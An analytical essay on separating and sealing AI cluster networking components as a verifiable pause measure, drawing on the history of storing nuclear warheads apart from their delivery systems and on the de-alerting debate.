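# Separating critical AI hardware components on the model of nuclear de-alerting

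## The proposal and the terms it needs

Component separation is a possible arms-control measure for artificial intelligence. The owner of a large computing cluster removes a part the cluster needs to train new AI models, such as its network switches, and puts it in sealed storage elsewhere. The expensive processors stay where they are. To break the agreement later, the owner has to open the store, bring the parts back, install them and test them. These steps take time, and inspectors can see them happening.

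The idea comes from nuclear arms control. Some nuclear states store warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. De-alerting refers to reversible physical changes that lengthen the time needed to launch a nuclear weapon. The worry in an AI agreement would be slightly different, because governments that had promised to stop training more powerful models would want to know that a partner could not secretly resume.

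Training means producing a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output. Inference means running the finished model for users. Separating the right component from a cluster would stop large-scale training but still allow much inference. Which component that is depends on how the cluster is put together.

### A cluster from chip to hall

The basic unit is the accelerator, a chip built for AI arithmetic. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia; Google's TPUs are another family. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the processor in the same package, holding the model's parameters close enough for the processor to read them quickly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that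 a large quantity of this memory, together with circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, makes an AI chip easy to tell from a phone chip.

Accelerators go into servers, which go into racks. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a typical recent rack, has 72 GPUs with a total of 13.5 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a vendor's design brief, uses this rack as its example and estimates that one can serve a model of six trillion parameters with memory to spare. Inside the rack, a dense copper backplane connects the chips in a scale-up network, which has the fastest links in the building. Packing chips tightly keeps the cables short, which reduces delay and cost, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

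To make many racks work as one machine, the operator connects them with a scale-out network of cables and switches, which receive data on one port and forward it through another. The cables can be copper over short distances but are glass fibre over longer ones. Each end of a fibre cable has an optical transceiver, a small module that turns electrical signals into light and back. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, a small cluster of H100s (a previous-generation Nvidia accelerator) connects every GPU to every other at 400 gigabits per second through one or two layers of switches. A large cluster needs more layers, and the cost of optics rises steeply. Operators therefore tend to build islands of well-connected racks, one or more to a building, and join the islands with longer-range transceivers at lower bandwidth. Transceivers that reach more than two kilometres cost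 at least ten times as much.

All this hardware also needs power and cooling. A single Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Training is especially hard on the power supply because the GPUs work in unison, so hundreds of thousands of them can power up and down within milliseconds. Drew Baglino, a former Tesla executive whose company makes equipment to smooth such swings, said in Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) that a one-gigawatt facility may draw 1.5 gigawatts for a split second.

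Because training machines work in unison, the scale-out network is the natural candidate for removal. In ordinary large-scale training, many copies of the model each process a share of the data, compute corrections to the parameters (gradients), and combine them with the other copies' corrections before taking the next step. Copies that serve users don't need to exchange data with each other. On a test cluster of only two machines, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured roughly 100,000 times as much traffic between the machines during training as during inference. OpenAI reports that in the network of its Stargate supercomputers, a single failed link or switch used to crash a training job often, or stall it for many seconds. The company has since worked to make jobs survive such failures, so removing a handful of cables would probably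 achieve little. A separation has to remove enough of the network that rerouting cannot compensate.

### Reassembly time, breakout time and warning margin

Three quantities decide how much protection a separation gives. Reassembly time runs from a decision to reconnect a cluster until the cluster can train at full scale again. Breakout time runs from a decision to break the agreement until the violator reaches the forbidden result; Scher and colleagues, who want to prevent superintelligence, count from the moment a group starts trying to create one to the moment it succeeds. Warning margin is what remains of the breakout time after other states have noticed the breach and acted on it. For AI:

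breakout time = reassembly time + training time

warning margin = breakout time − (detection time + response time)

A negative margin means that the violator finishes before anyone can intervene.

Lucid Computing uses as its baseline a training run of about 10^27 arithmetic operations, which would occupy about 32,000 unrestricted GPUs for three months. If reassembly takes 30 days, detection 5 and response 60 (all three figures are invented for this example), breakout time is 120 days and the warning margin is 55. If the cluster had stayed whole, reassembly time would be zero, and detection would probably take longer because a covert run on an intact cluster begins with a typed command. If detection took 20 days, the margin would be 10. Separation therefore adds 45 days in this example, 30 from the reassembly delay and 15 from earlier detection.

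The result is sensitive to cluster size. Ten times as many GPUs, at the same efficiency, would finish the run in nine days. Breakout time would then fall to 39 days and the margin to minus 26 days, even with the parts in storage. Reassembly would have to take 56 days to bring the margin back to zero.

The result that the agreement forbids matters just as much. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach that limit. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would need about three hours. Under such a limit, reassembly would account for nearly all of the breakout time. If the agreement instead forbids superintelligence, which might take several training runs and much research in between, reassembly could be a small part of the breakout time.

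Detection time depends on how closely a cluster is monitored. The draft suggests placing clusters where inspectors can reach any of them within 12 hours from an airport with international flights. If a cluster has no camera or resident inspector, detection time includes both the time before anyone becomes suspicious and the inspectors' journey.

### Existing proposals

No published proposal appears to work out in any detail how cluster components would be kept in sealed storage. Anyone designing such a measure has to assemble it from existing ideas, most of which come from work on verifying AI agreements.

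The fullest catalogue is in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), which lists two measures under emergency chip shutdown. An operator can unplug a whole data centre from its main and backup power, which outsiders could confirm from its power draw, what they know of its generators, or perhaps thermal imaging. Or the operator can unplug only the AI chips and leave the rest of the building running, while cameras or visiting inspectors check that the chips are idle. Since an accelerator needs a rack, cooling and a network to operate, stacking all the chips on a table can be enough to prove they are idle. Scher and Thiergart reserve shutdown for emergencies and transitions because idle chips mean lost services and income.

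For longer periods, Scher and Thiergart favour pods, groups of perhaps 128 accelerators with fast links inside and very slow links to the outside. Kulp and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that manufacturers build chips in fixed sets like these. Scher and Thiergart would get the same effect in existing data centres by changing the networking equipment. Unplugging the cables between pods would work, they write, but "may not be a desirable long-term solution". They prefer new equipment with a visible physical switch between a slow and a fast setting, which is useful partly because operators sometimes have legitimate reasons to use the fast one. At the limit the catalogue suggests, loading one large model into a pod would take about 75 days, so a design with no fast network would need another way to load models.

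The pod approach is easy to reverse. This helps if large training runs later become safe, and it makes it easier for states to sign, since they keep a way out. But Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a new government could also abandon the agreement and restore the fast links almost at once. They cite the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a comparable event. Sealed storage is best understood as a response to this problem, because it keeps the measure reversible but delays the reversal.

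Other proposals use parts of the same approach. Lucid Computing proposes regrouping data centres into pods sized for inference, with devices that throttle traffic at each pod's boundary. The design had no working implementation when the company published it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes a plan closer to separation. Governments would disconnect the high-speed cables between racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes per second, and could install copper connections that run at internet speeds, around 100 megabytes per second. The essay concludes that governments could do this securely with a year of lead time. Its description of the method covers removing the cables but not storing them.

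A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, also provides relevant legal language. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would gather every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. Article VII covers how owners use the chips there. If the treaty's technical body finds that it cannot verify that use well enough, paragraph 3 requires the owner to power the hardware off, with inspectors or other approved means continually confirming that it stays off. Paragraph 4 lets the same body restrict bandwidth between chips, or between chips and the data-centre network. Removing the scale-out network and locking it away would fit between these two paragraphs, because it would restrict bandwidth, as in paragraph 4, and would be verified by continuously checking a physical state, as in paragraph 3. Article V would also help,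 since it obliges each state to register the interconnects of its clusters along with the chips and forbids salvaging components from decommissioned hardware without permission.

The drafters also considered destroying the chips, which would lengthen breakout time far more. A violator would first have to build up chip production, which is slow and conspicuous. Given that monitoring seemed feasible, they decided that the extra time was not clearly worth losing everything the chips could do. Separation adds less time than destruction but sacrifices much less, and the case for it is strongest where one doubts that monitoring will last.

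*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into keeping new chips out of uncontrolled hands, finding hidden chips that already exist, and keeping controlled chips from escaping control. Separation serves the last of these aims. The paper's survey of eight proposals lists many policies for preventing escape, including on-site inspectors, bandwidth restrictions and kill switches, but does not list keeping parts under seal.

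Koopmanschap and Barten expect the escape problem to remain solvable, because an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point. By contrast, they expect finding hidden chips to become intractable as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks. Separation does nothing about hidden chips, since a secret cluster keeps its switches, so their analysis suggests that it would reinforce the part of the regime that needs it least. However, a shutdown is reliable only while the inspectors are in the building. A state that expels them can restore the power from the same point, so its reassembly time is close to zero. Separation is therefore useful mainly against open withdrawal, and much less against concealment.

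Checking a store of parts requires no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections of data centres, chip factories and chip storage sites as "currently deployable", though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of the catalogue Scher and Thiergart wrote while working there in 2024 also holds that inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras almost immediately. A store of switches or transceivers should be no harder to visit than a store of chips, but it may hold many more items.

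A proposal of September 2026 would make breakout time the central term of an agreement to pause AI, following the Iran deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The parties would agree on how long a skilled and well-funded team should need to get from the permitted models to dangerous ones, then tighten or relax the limits on models and chips to preserve that interval. The proposed interval is two to three years, because AI progress is hard to predict and an estimate of three years might turn out to be one. The parties would maintain it by capping chips and destroying the most capable models. Sealing components would be an additional measure, and one they could reverse. Unless reassembly took many months, however, sealing would provide only a small part of the interval, and the caps would still have to provide most of it.

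## How nuclear states store warheads apart from delivery systems

Most of the world's usable nuclear warheads are in storage. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimate that the nine nuclear states had about 9,745 warheads for potential military use in January 2026. About 4,012 were with missiles and aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert, and the other 5,700 or so were in central stores. The yearbook's tables summarise the Nuclear Notebook, a series of country estimates that Kristensen and Korda also write for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

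Missiles on high alert already have their warheads fitted. In *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, Kristensen and McKinzie (2012) estimated that nearly all American land-based missiles could launch within five minutes of the president issuing the codes, and that a submarine on station needed up to 15 minutes. They counted about 1,940 warheads on alert worldwide: 920 American, 890 Russian, 80 French and 48 British. China, India, Pakistan and Israel had none, because they kept their warheads unmated, meaning not fitted to missiles or loaded on aircraft. The 2026 alert figure is slightly higher, but the two counts may use slightly different definitions.

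### The withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

Much of today's separation began with the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, a set of pledges that the American, Soviet and Russian presidents announced in 1991 and 1992. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took all American strategic bombers off alert. He also promised to remove non-strategic (shorter-range, or tactical) weapons from ships, attack submarines and naval aircraft, and to destroy the short-range weapons that ground forces launched. He chose not to negotiate first, arguing that long talks would only keep the weapons in place. On 5 October the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, answered with similar pledges, which Boris Yeltsin extended for Russia in 1992.

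The initiatives moved thousands of weapons quickly but did not provide for inspections. The United States reportedly completed its share by 1994. American officials later raised concerns about Russia's compliance, which Russia rejected. In 2015 a Russian ambassador said that the country had cut its tactical arsenal fourfold and moved the rest to central storage on its own territory. Russia has never published the numbers outsiders would need to check this.

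The United States has kept its bombers off alert. In 2012, by Kristensen and McKinzie's estimate, it kept only a few hundred of its roughly 1,300 bomber warheads at bomber bases and the rest in central storage. It could load the aircraft within a few days. According to *Evidence of absence*, a 2018 study by Podvig, Snyder and Wan, Barksdale base in Louisiana had nuclear-capable B-52s but no warheads, because their weapons were all at Minot in North Dakota. The Air Force was already planning to restore nuclear storage at Barksdale.

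Storage also depends on custodians knowing what leaves the site. In 2007, a B-52 carried six nuclear cruise missiles across the United States without anyone realising they were on board.

### Russia's central and base-level stores

In Russia, the 12th Main Directorate of the Ministry of Defence physically holds nearly all warheads outside the alert force and controls access to them. *Lock them Up* (Podvig and Serrat, 2017), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes how the directorate collects weapons from the assembly plant, maintains them and delivers them to combat units. It transfers custody of a weapon only once the weapon is on a delivery system that goes on combat duty. In peacetime this happens only with intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. An army or air force commander may therefore have a nuclear-capable missile without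 holding the warhead for it.

The directorate runs 12 national-level stores and has 34 base-level units, nearly all of which have their own store. Each base-level store belongs to a national one, which may be several hundred kilometres away. The national store Vologda-20, for instance, has five base-level stores: two at missile divisions, two at air bases and one in Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave on the Baltic. Since at least 2007 Russian officials have said that non-strategic weapons are not deployed, and they have repeatedly said that these weapons are in central storage. Podvig and Serrat take this to mean the 12 national sites. They estimate that Russia has about 2,000 non-strategic weapons. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command credited Russia with about 4,600 warheads, 2,600 of them for strategic forces, which also leaves about 2,000. Kristensen and Korda think the total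 is probably closer to 4,400.

A non-strategic warhead would normally reach its launcher in two stages. During what Russian doctrine calls a "threatening period", the directorate would move it from the national store to a base-level store, where it can be guarded and maintained for a considerable time. If ordered, a crew would then take it to the unit and mate it with its delivery system. In a genuine crisis, the directorate could skip the base-level store. Ten of the 12 national sites have mobile units that can carry warheads by truck, and perhaps by rail or air, directly to the launchers and arm them in the field. Podvig and Serrat doubt that Russia could sustain such a field deployment for long, since warheads need protection and regular servicing. Russia does rehearse the process, and reportedly moved weapons from national to base-level stores in a February 2013 exercise.

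There is no public figure for how long this takes. Podvig and Serrat reconstruct the sequence from open sources, including a semi-official history of the directorate, but give no duration for any step. Driving is probably a small part of the total. As an illustration, a convoy averaging 40 kilometres an hour would cover 400 kilometres in ten hours. Loading, guarding and mating the warheads would add to that. The time for one warhead is also a poor guide to the time for several hundred, which would depend on the number of trucks and trained crews. Estimates of how long an AI cluster would take to reassemble face the same problem, because the time would depend on the number of switches and technicians.

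Warheads for Russia's long-range bombers are probably kept closer to their aircraft, in a base-level store that can be several kilometres from the airfield. The cruise missiles stay at the air base. Crews from the directorate would bring the warheads to the missiles, attach them and take the armed missiles to the aircraft. Gravity bombs come complete and need no assembly.

Russia may now also have a store abroad. In December 2024, President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus claimed that his country held dozens of Russian nuclear weapons. The most likely location is a military depot near Asipovichy, in central Belarus. By the end of 2025, the depot had several new layers of fencing, high-security garages, a rail transfer site, radiation monitors and air defence positions. Belarus also has Russian missiles and aircraft that can deliver nuclear weapons, including the new Oreshnik missile, so warheads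 at the depot would have a much shorter journey to their delivery systems than warheads in a Russian national store. Yet Kristensen and Korda found no conclusive public evidence that any warheads had arrived. Satellites could track the construction in detail but could not show what was inside. Anyone unable to enter a sealed store of AI components would have the same difficulty checking its contents.

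### American bombs in vaults under allied aircraft

The American weapons in Europe are stored a few metres from the aircraft that would carry them. On the host bases, each aircraft has its own protective shelter, with a vault under the floor that can hold up to four B61 gravity bombs. The aircraft at most of these bases belong to the host country, but the United States keeps custody of the bombs. At one base each in Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, a US Air Force squadron of about 110 people guards and maintains the bombs, and would hand them to the local wing commander only on orders from the American leadership. At Aviano, a second Italian base, an American fighter wing holds the bombs.

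The US Air Force has said that spreading the bombs out and keeping them with the aircraft makes them harder to destroy and quicker to use, and reduces what foreign intelligence can observe. Maintenance teams bring a workshop truck into the shelter so they can take a bomb apart for repair without moving it outside. A store meant to reassure another state should instead make its contents slow to bring into use and any movement of them easy to see.

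NATO lengthened the declared readiness times of its nuclear-capable aircraft from minutes to weeks in 1995, and from weeks to months in 2002. Under the plans that Kristensen and McKinzie described in 2012, different units had 30, 180 or 365 days to be able to go on nuclear alert. These changes did not move the bombs that remained on the bases any further from the aircraft. The delay presumably comes from training crews, certifying aircraft and preparing the base, so a government could shorten it by changing its orders and practising more often. Kristensen and McKinzie concede that the bombs could be loaded out of sight inside the shelters, but they expect that related activity would probably reveal it.

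Incirlik in Turkey is an exception because the United States keeps bombs there but, as of 2017, had no fighter wing at the base to carry them. Turkish pilots reportedly were no longer certified for nuclear missions, so American aircraft would have to fly in before the bombs could be used. Podvig and Serrat regard Incirlik as the existing arrangement closest to their proposal, in which both sides would keep their non-strategic warheads in a few central stores away from operational units.

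In January 2025 the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads announced that the B61-12 bomb was fully deployed abroad, replacing the older versions. A guided tail makes the new bomb more accurate, so it can achieve the same effect with a smaller explosion. Estimates of the number of bombs in Europe have fallen from about 180 in 2017 to about 150 in 2020 (Podvig, 2020, *Nuclear Weapons in Europe after the INF Treaty*) and to between 100 and 120 in January 2026. But the number of places that could store them is growing. The United States is modernising up to 180 vaults across Europe, probably including dozens of empty ones on bases without bombs. It is also upgrading vaults at Lakenheath in England, where Kristensen and Korda think some bombs may already be. Weapons can be brought back faster if working vaults are already in place, so an agreement that removes the weapons but leaves the vaults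 achieves less than it appears to.

### China, India and Pakistan

In 2012 China had about 240 warheads. None was mated to a delivery system, and according to Kristensen and McKinzie, none was in military custody. The stockpile has since grown to about 620, and Kristensen and Korda believe the vast majority are still in central and regional storage. But the US Department of Defense has indicated that a few mobile missile battalions may now carry warheads during peacetime exercises. It also reported in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, and some of those may receive warheads during training. American officials have said privately that a Chinese submarine on near-continuous patrol may be armed as well. From this, Kristensen and Korda estimate that up to 34 Chinese warheads may be with operational forces.

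India, which has about 190 warheads, appears to be moving in the same direction. It has begun to keep missiles in sealed launch canisters and to send submarines on occasional deterrence patrols. SIPRI's table lists 12 deployed Indian warheads, as The Wire's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads mounted on missiles during peacetime* reported. Kristensen and Korda assign the new deployment to a single submarine, but say only that India "may have started" to deploy the warheads.

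The new deployments in the 2026 estimates are Chinese and Indian. Pakistan has about 170 warheads, and according to the 2012 assessment, its warheads were not mated with deployed missiles or aircraft. Pakistan is still developing sea-based weapons, which could eventually make this separation harder to maintain there too.

Separation has weakened in both China and India as their delivery systems have changed. A warhead can be brought to a truck-mounted missile in its garage, but not to a submarine on patrol. In 1998 the British government rejected a proposal to store its submarines' warheads ashore, saying that a submarine-based deterrent would not be credible that way. Instead, it lengthened the notice to fire from minutes to days and left the warheads on the missiles. A state that wants its components to stay separable has to consider whether the systems it buys next will allow it. The same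 applies to AI clusters as manufacturers build more of the network into the rack.

### What each kind of distance buys

The published times do not increase consistently with distance. The figures below come from Kristensen and McKinzie, except for the Russian case, where Podvig and Serrat describe the steps but give no times.

| Where the warhead is | Example | Time until ready for use |
|---|---|---|
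| On the missile | American land-based missiles, 2012 | About 5 minutes |
| In a vault under the aircraft | American bombs at NATO bases, 2012 | 30, 180 or 365 days, as declared |
| In a store at the base or in central storage | American strategic bombers, 2012 | A few days |
| In a national store, up to several hundred kilometres from the base-level store | Russian non-strategic warheads | No published figure |
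| In reserve, after removal from deployed missiles | American reserve warheads, 2001 plans | Weeks at the least, probably months or years |
| In storage, with the aircraft reassigned to conventional missions | American B-1B bombers, from 1997 | Six months |

NATO's bombs are stored closer to their delivery systems than any other weapons in the table, but they have one of the longest delays because NATO's figures measure the readiness of whole units. The vault alone adds very little delay. Someone with the codes and the authority only has to raise the bomb and load it onto the aircraft, and the shelter hides the work. The main safeguard is that the people guarding the bomb and the people flying the aircraft usually belong to different states.

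Warheads stored in a separate building on or near the base must be moved a few kilometres, with some handling in the open, before they can be loaded. For the American bombers, the whole process took days, although some of their warheads would have had to come from much further away. Observers can also notice the movement across the base.

Storing warheads hundreds of kilometres from their delivery systems adds hours of travel, though the separation may provide more warning than delay, since a guarded convoy on a public road or railway is hard to conceal. The distance helps only if the delivery systems cannot move to the warheads. Podvig and Serrat point out that a state could load an aircraft near the central store and then send it to almost any air base. At Incirlik, aircraft would also fly in to collect the bombs. A data centre cannot be flown to where its switches are stored, so distance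 should be a more dependable obstacle for AI hardware than for bombers, provided that the owner cannot obtain other switches nearby.

The longest delays in the table involve more than transport. In the early 2000s the United States planned to take warheads off missiles and keep them in reserve. Asked by a journalist whether this was de-alerting, Assistant Secretary of Defense J. D. Crouch said that restoring them would take weeks at the very least, and more likely months or years. The Air Force had to keep a plan for returning the B-1B bomber to nuclear missions within six months. It later welded a metal sleeve into the aircraft's attachment points for cruise missile pylons and removed the connectors that carried the arming signal. Reversing these changes takes workshop time on every aircraft. For AI hardware, this suggests that requiring work on each unit at the receiving end may add more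 delay than storing components in a remote warehouse.

### Which arrangements another state has checked

Very few arrangements for storing warheads apart from delivery systems have had any outside check. Podvig and colleagues surveyed past withdrawals of nuclear weapons and found no case in which another state had fully and directly verified the removal. States instead checked the delivery systems or relied on circumstantial evidence and each other's announcements.

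Cuba in 1962 shows how verification can fail. The Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles under United Nations inspection, but Cuba refused inspectors, so the United States watched the departing ships from the air and sea instead. It did not know that nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons remained in Cuba. The Soviet Union later removed those too, again without verification.

The closest thing to direct observation came after the Soviet Union broke up, when a 1994 statement by Ukraine, Russia and the United States allowed Ukrainian experts to monitor the shipment of warheads from Ukraine to Russia. The monitoring covered the journey, but several former Soviet republics still complained that they did not know what had happened to their weapons. Nobody verified the American withdrawal of nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. South Korea's president announced it, and the United States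 did not formally affirm until 2005 that it had no nuclear weapons there. Independent researchers, not governments, revealed that American bombs had left Greece and Britain.

Treaty inspectors had more access to missiles than to warhead storage sites. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors watch the destruction of missiles and the closure of bases. New START, the 2010 treaty on strategic weapons, let inspectors count the warheads on a missile of their choice, but it limited only deployed warheads, so storage sites remained closed to them. No such treaty covered non-strategic weapons, so neither Russia's national stores nor the NATO vaults were open to inspection. The United States and Russia exchanged unverified yearly declarations of their sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles until 2009.

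New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement, so it no longer provides official data on deployed American and Russian strategic forces. Current estimates are based on satellite images, government statements and analysts' judgement, and the estimates for China depend partly on private remarks by American officials.

Nuclear states have stored warheads apart from delivery systems, but there are almost no examples of foreign inspectors checking what is in the stores, largely because of secrecy. Close inspection of a warhead could reveal its design, and states have been reluctant to disclose even how many warheads they have and where they keep them. Podvig and Serrat therefore propose leaving the stores closed and inspecting the emptied bases. Network switches and optical transceivers are commercial products that an inspector could open, count and photograph with much less risk, so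 an AI agreement could reasonably require access to the store itself.

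## Tests for a separation, from the de-alerting debate

Analysts have argued most about the American and Russian missiles on high alert, whose components neither country has separated. In the late 1990s their debate produced criteria for judging a separation and one serious objection, that in a crisis both sides would race to undo it. Most of the criteria carry over to AI hardware, but some need changing first.

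### The case for slower launches

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. The alarm reached President Yeltsin, who consulted his advisers by telephone while holding the electronic case for ordering a nuclear strike. The case had never before been activated in an emergency. After about eight minutes, with a few minutes left before the deadline for responding to an attack, officers concluded that the rocket was heading out to sea. It was an American scientific probe. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the right people.

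Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel used the incident to argue for de-alerting in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997). Both countries were ready to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the incoming missiles land. Missiles from a nearby submarine could arrive in 15 minutes, so Russia's procedures allowed a few minutes each to detect an attack, decide and send the order. Only a third of Russia's modern early-warning radars worked at the time. If missiles took hours or days to prepare, leaders would have to wait out a false alarm, and a rebellious officer would find it harder to fire a missile. The Union of Concerned Scientists made the same case in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), when American crews still had only three or four minutes to judge whether a warning was real.

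Some observers thought the Russian system had worked as it should during the incident, as Bailey and Barish (1998) point out in *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, a critique from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory.

Blair and colleagues wanted the United States to act first, without waiting for a treaty. They expected Russia to follow and most of the work to take a year or two. Six American submarines with up to 576 warheads would remain hidden at sea, a force they considered ample to deter an attack. Blair added options in a later book chapter, *De-alerting Strategic Forces*. The first two measures below come from the 1997 article and the other three from the chapter.

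| Measure | Work needed to reverse it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the launchers of truck-mounted missiles | Restore each launcher | At least a few hours |
| Keep submarines at sea on low alert | Prepare the missiles for launch | At least 24 hours |
| Set a safety switch in each silo and leave an electronic device off submarine launch tubes | Reset the switches and install the devices | About 24 hours |
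| Store warheads in empty silos or tubes beside the missiles | Fit each warhead to its missile | Days to weeks |
| Move warheads to depots on land | Transport and fit each warhead | Weeks to months |

Inspections under START I, the US–Russian arms treaty then in force, could have checked most of the 1997 measures. For the longer term, Blair and colleagues suggested electronic seals that would report by satellite if anyone put a removed component back into a missile.

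### How removing warheads scored

Karas, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, another American weapons laboratory, published *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons* in 2001 but had largely finished it in 1998. Karas took the risks seriously but began with the reasons for keeping missiles on alert. One is that a missile able to leave its silo within minutes can escape an incoming strike. Removing this escape while leaving the threat in place could make matters worse, so Karas set out five criteria and applied them to each proposal, including the removal of warheads from land-based missiles.

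Removing warheads met the first criterion, visibility, fairly well, provided governments could tolerate some slow cheating. Inspectors could open a random sample of missiles, and sensors could report when a silo door opened. Edenburn and Trost, in *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis*, rate random monitoring with door sensors among the most promising options for high confidence. Karas saw little advantage in also monitoring the removed warheads. Tracking each one from missile to store would be very difficult, and the owner might have spares elsewhere, so inspectors would have to watch the missiles anyway.

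The second was expense. A Russian analyst had calculated that each missile division would need a store for 180 to 200 warheads, costing several million dollars, plus electronic dummies to keep the missiles in working order. Karas disagreed, arguing that the warheads could go to existing central depots, because putting them back on the missiles would take far longer than transporting them.

The effect on survivability was a bigger problem. Russian missiles without warheads could not escape an attack by launching, while American submarines at sea could still destroy them in their silos. Because Russia depended more on land-based missiles than the United States did, the same measure would have weakened Russia more.

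Karas also wanted both sides to need about the same time to restore their forces. Reloading one missile would take hours to days, and reloading tens or hundreds would take weeks to months. In an earlier book, Blair estimated that reloading the whole American land-based force would take years, because the Air Force had too few transporters, warhead bays and trained crews. Some Russian missiles carried ten warheads, so reloading each one would restore more firepower. But the United States could load its bombers within days. Equal delays for one type of missile would therefore not have given the two countries equal delays overall.

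The last criterion was that de-alerting should not hold up the negotiated reductions. Karas thought agreeing on verified de-alerting could take as long as agreeing on the reductions. Separating warheads also raised a sixth concern, theft, because a warhead in storage might be less well protected than one on a missile.

Karas found no measure that convincingly met all the criteria, but acknowledged that the result depended on how strictly one applied them. Someone who thinks a few hundred hidden warheads are enough to deter any attack will worry less about survivability or unequal delays. Karas was more positive about removing warheads from missiles that a treaty had already scheduled for destruction. Neither side expected to need those missiles again, so how quickly or safely they could return to service mattered much less.

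### The re-alerting race

The objection about a race applies even when both sides have carried out the same measures and can verify them. It runs as follows:

1. Two states take most of their missiles off alert.
2. A crisis begins, and one state starts to restore its missiles, perhaps only as a precaution.
3. The other state notices. It cannot tell a precaution from preparation for an attack, so it starts to restore its own.
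4. The state that finishes first has usable missiles while its rival's missiles and stored warheads are still defenceless.
5. Both states can foresee this, so each has a reason to start early, and the one in the lead has a reason to strike before the other catches up.

Bailey and Barish called this a "regeneration race" and thought that keeping warheads "in escrow", away from their missiles, would make it worse. The United States would probably put its warheads in a few stores, which an enemy could destroy with a few weapons. Inspectors could never be certain that the other side had no duplicate warheads. States would also have to practise returning to alert so that they could restore their forces in time, and they might skip safety precautions as they streamlined the process. In a crisis, the host government might come to see resident inspectors as enemy agents and restrict their access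 just when others most needed their reports.

Blair accepted part of this argument. Deeper separation is easier to verify, but verification also matters more, because a few hidden weapons could threaten all the warheads in the depots. His conditions for using depots included an exact count of every warhead, the participation of all five recognised nuclear powers, an agreed procedure for returning to alert, and depots that could withstand a small nuclear attack. The Pentagon rejected the whole approach. In 1999 it told Congress that many de-alerting measures were unverifiable, and that those it could verify, such as removing warheads, might set off a dangerous chain of events in a crisis.

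Kristensen and McKinzie call the re-alerting race a "straw man". Under existing war plans, both countries would send more submarines to sea and load and disperse their bombers in a crisis, so a race could already happen. They also point to the withdrawals of the 1990s. General Colin Powell, then America's most senior military officer, had warned that reloading nuclear weapons onto ships during a crisis could send an exaggerated signal. Two years later the United States took the weapons off its ships, and neither this nor any later step proved destabilising. But Kristensen and McKinzie describe no crisis in which a state tried to put such weapons back, so the record is stronger evidence for the safety of de-alerting than for the safety of reversing it.

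They also doubt that winning the race would be worth much. In one example, two countries each have ten missiles in silos, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each silo. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that at least one missile survives, with ten warheads to fire at the attacker's cities. For the forces of 2012, they estimated that a surprise attack on a fully de-alerted Russia would leave it about 37 usable warheads, enough to cause possibly 115 million or more casualties in American cities. An attacker would have to be reckless to accept such odds, although the argument assumes that leaders calculate calmly in a crisis.

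Delay is also valuable in itself, because it gives both sides time to consider whether the quarrel is worth a fight. Karas compares them to gunslingers who have left their guns with the barkeep but can still fetch them. Kristensen and McKinzie say that a race that takes three months is much better than one that takes three hours.

### Delay and signal

Podvig (2005), in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch*, made the more radical argument that de-alerting should be undetectable because of the danger of a race. A submarine that stays out of range of its targets cannot take part in a hasty launch, even if no one else knows where it is. If the other side cannot see the measure, it cannot see its reversal either, so it has nothing to race against.

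*De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces* describes a measure that provides both a delay and a signal. Crews would cover each missile silo with 20 metres of earth, which would take bulldozers some hours to clear. Sensors on the heap would transmit an authenticated "undisturbed" message every minute or so. Without the earth, sensors on the silo would still provide a signal, but almost nothing would delay a launch.

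For an AI agreement, the difference affects the warning margin. The table below extends the earlier invented example to four arrangements, keeping the 60-day response time. Outsiders again need 20 days to recognise forbidden training once it starts, but only 5 days to confirm that someone has broken a seal.

| Arrangement | Breakout time | Detection time | Warning margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster intact, no seals | 90 days | 20 days | 10 days |
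| Network in place but switched off under a monitored seal | 90 days | 5 days | 25 days |
| Parts removed, but nobody watching the store or cluster | 120 days | 50 days | 10 days |
| Parts removed, with store and cluster monitored | 120 days | 5 days | 55 days |

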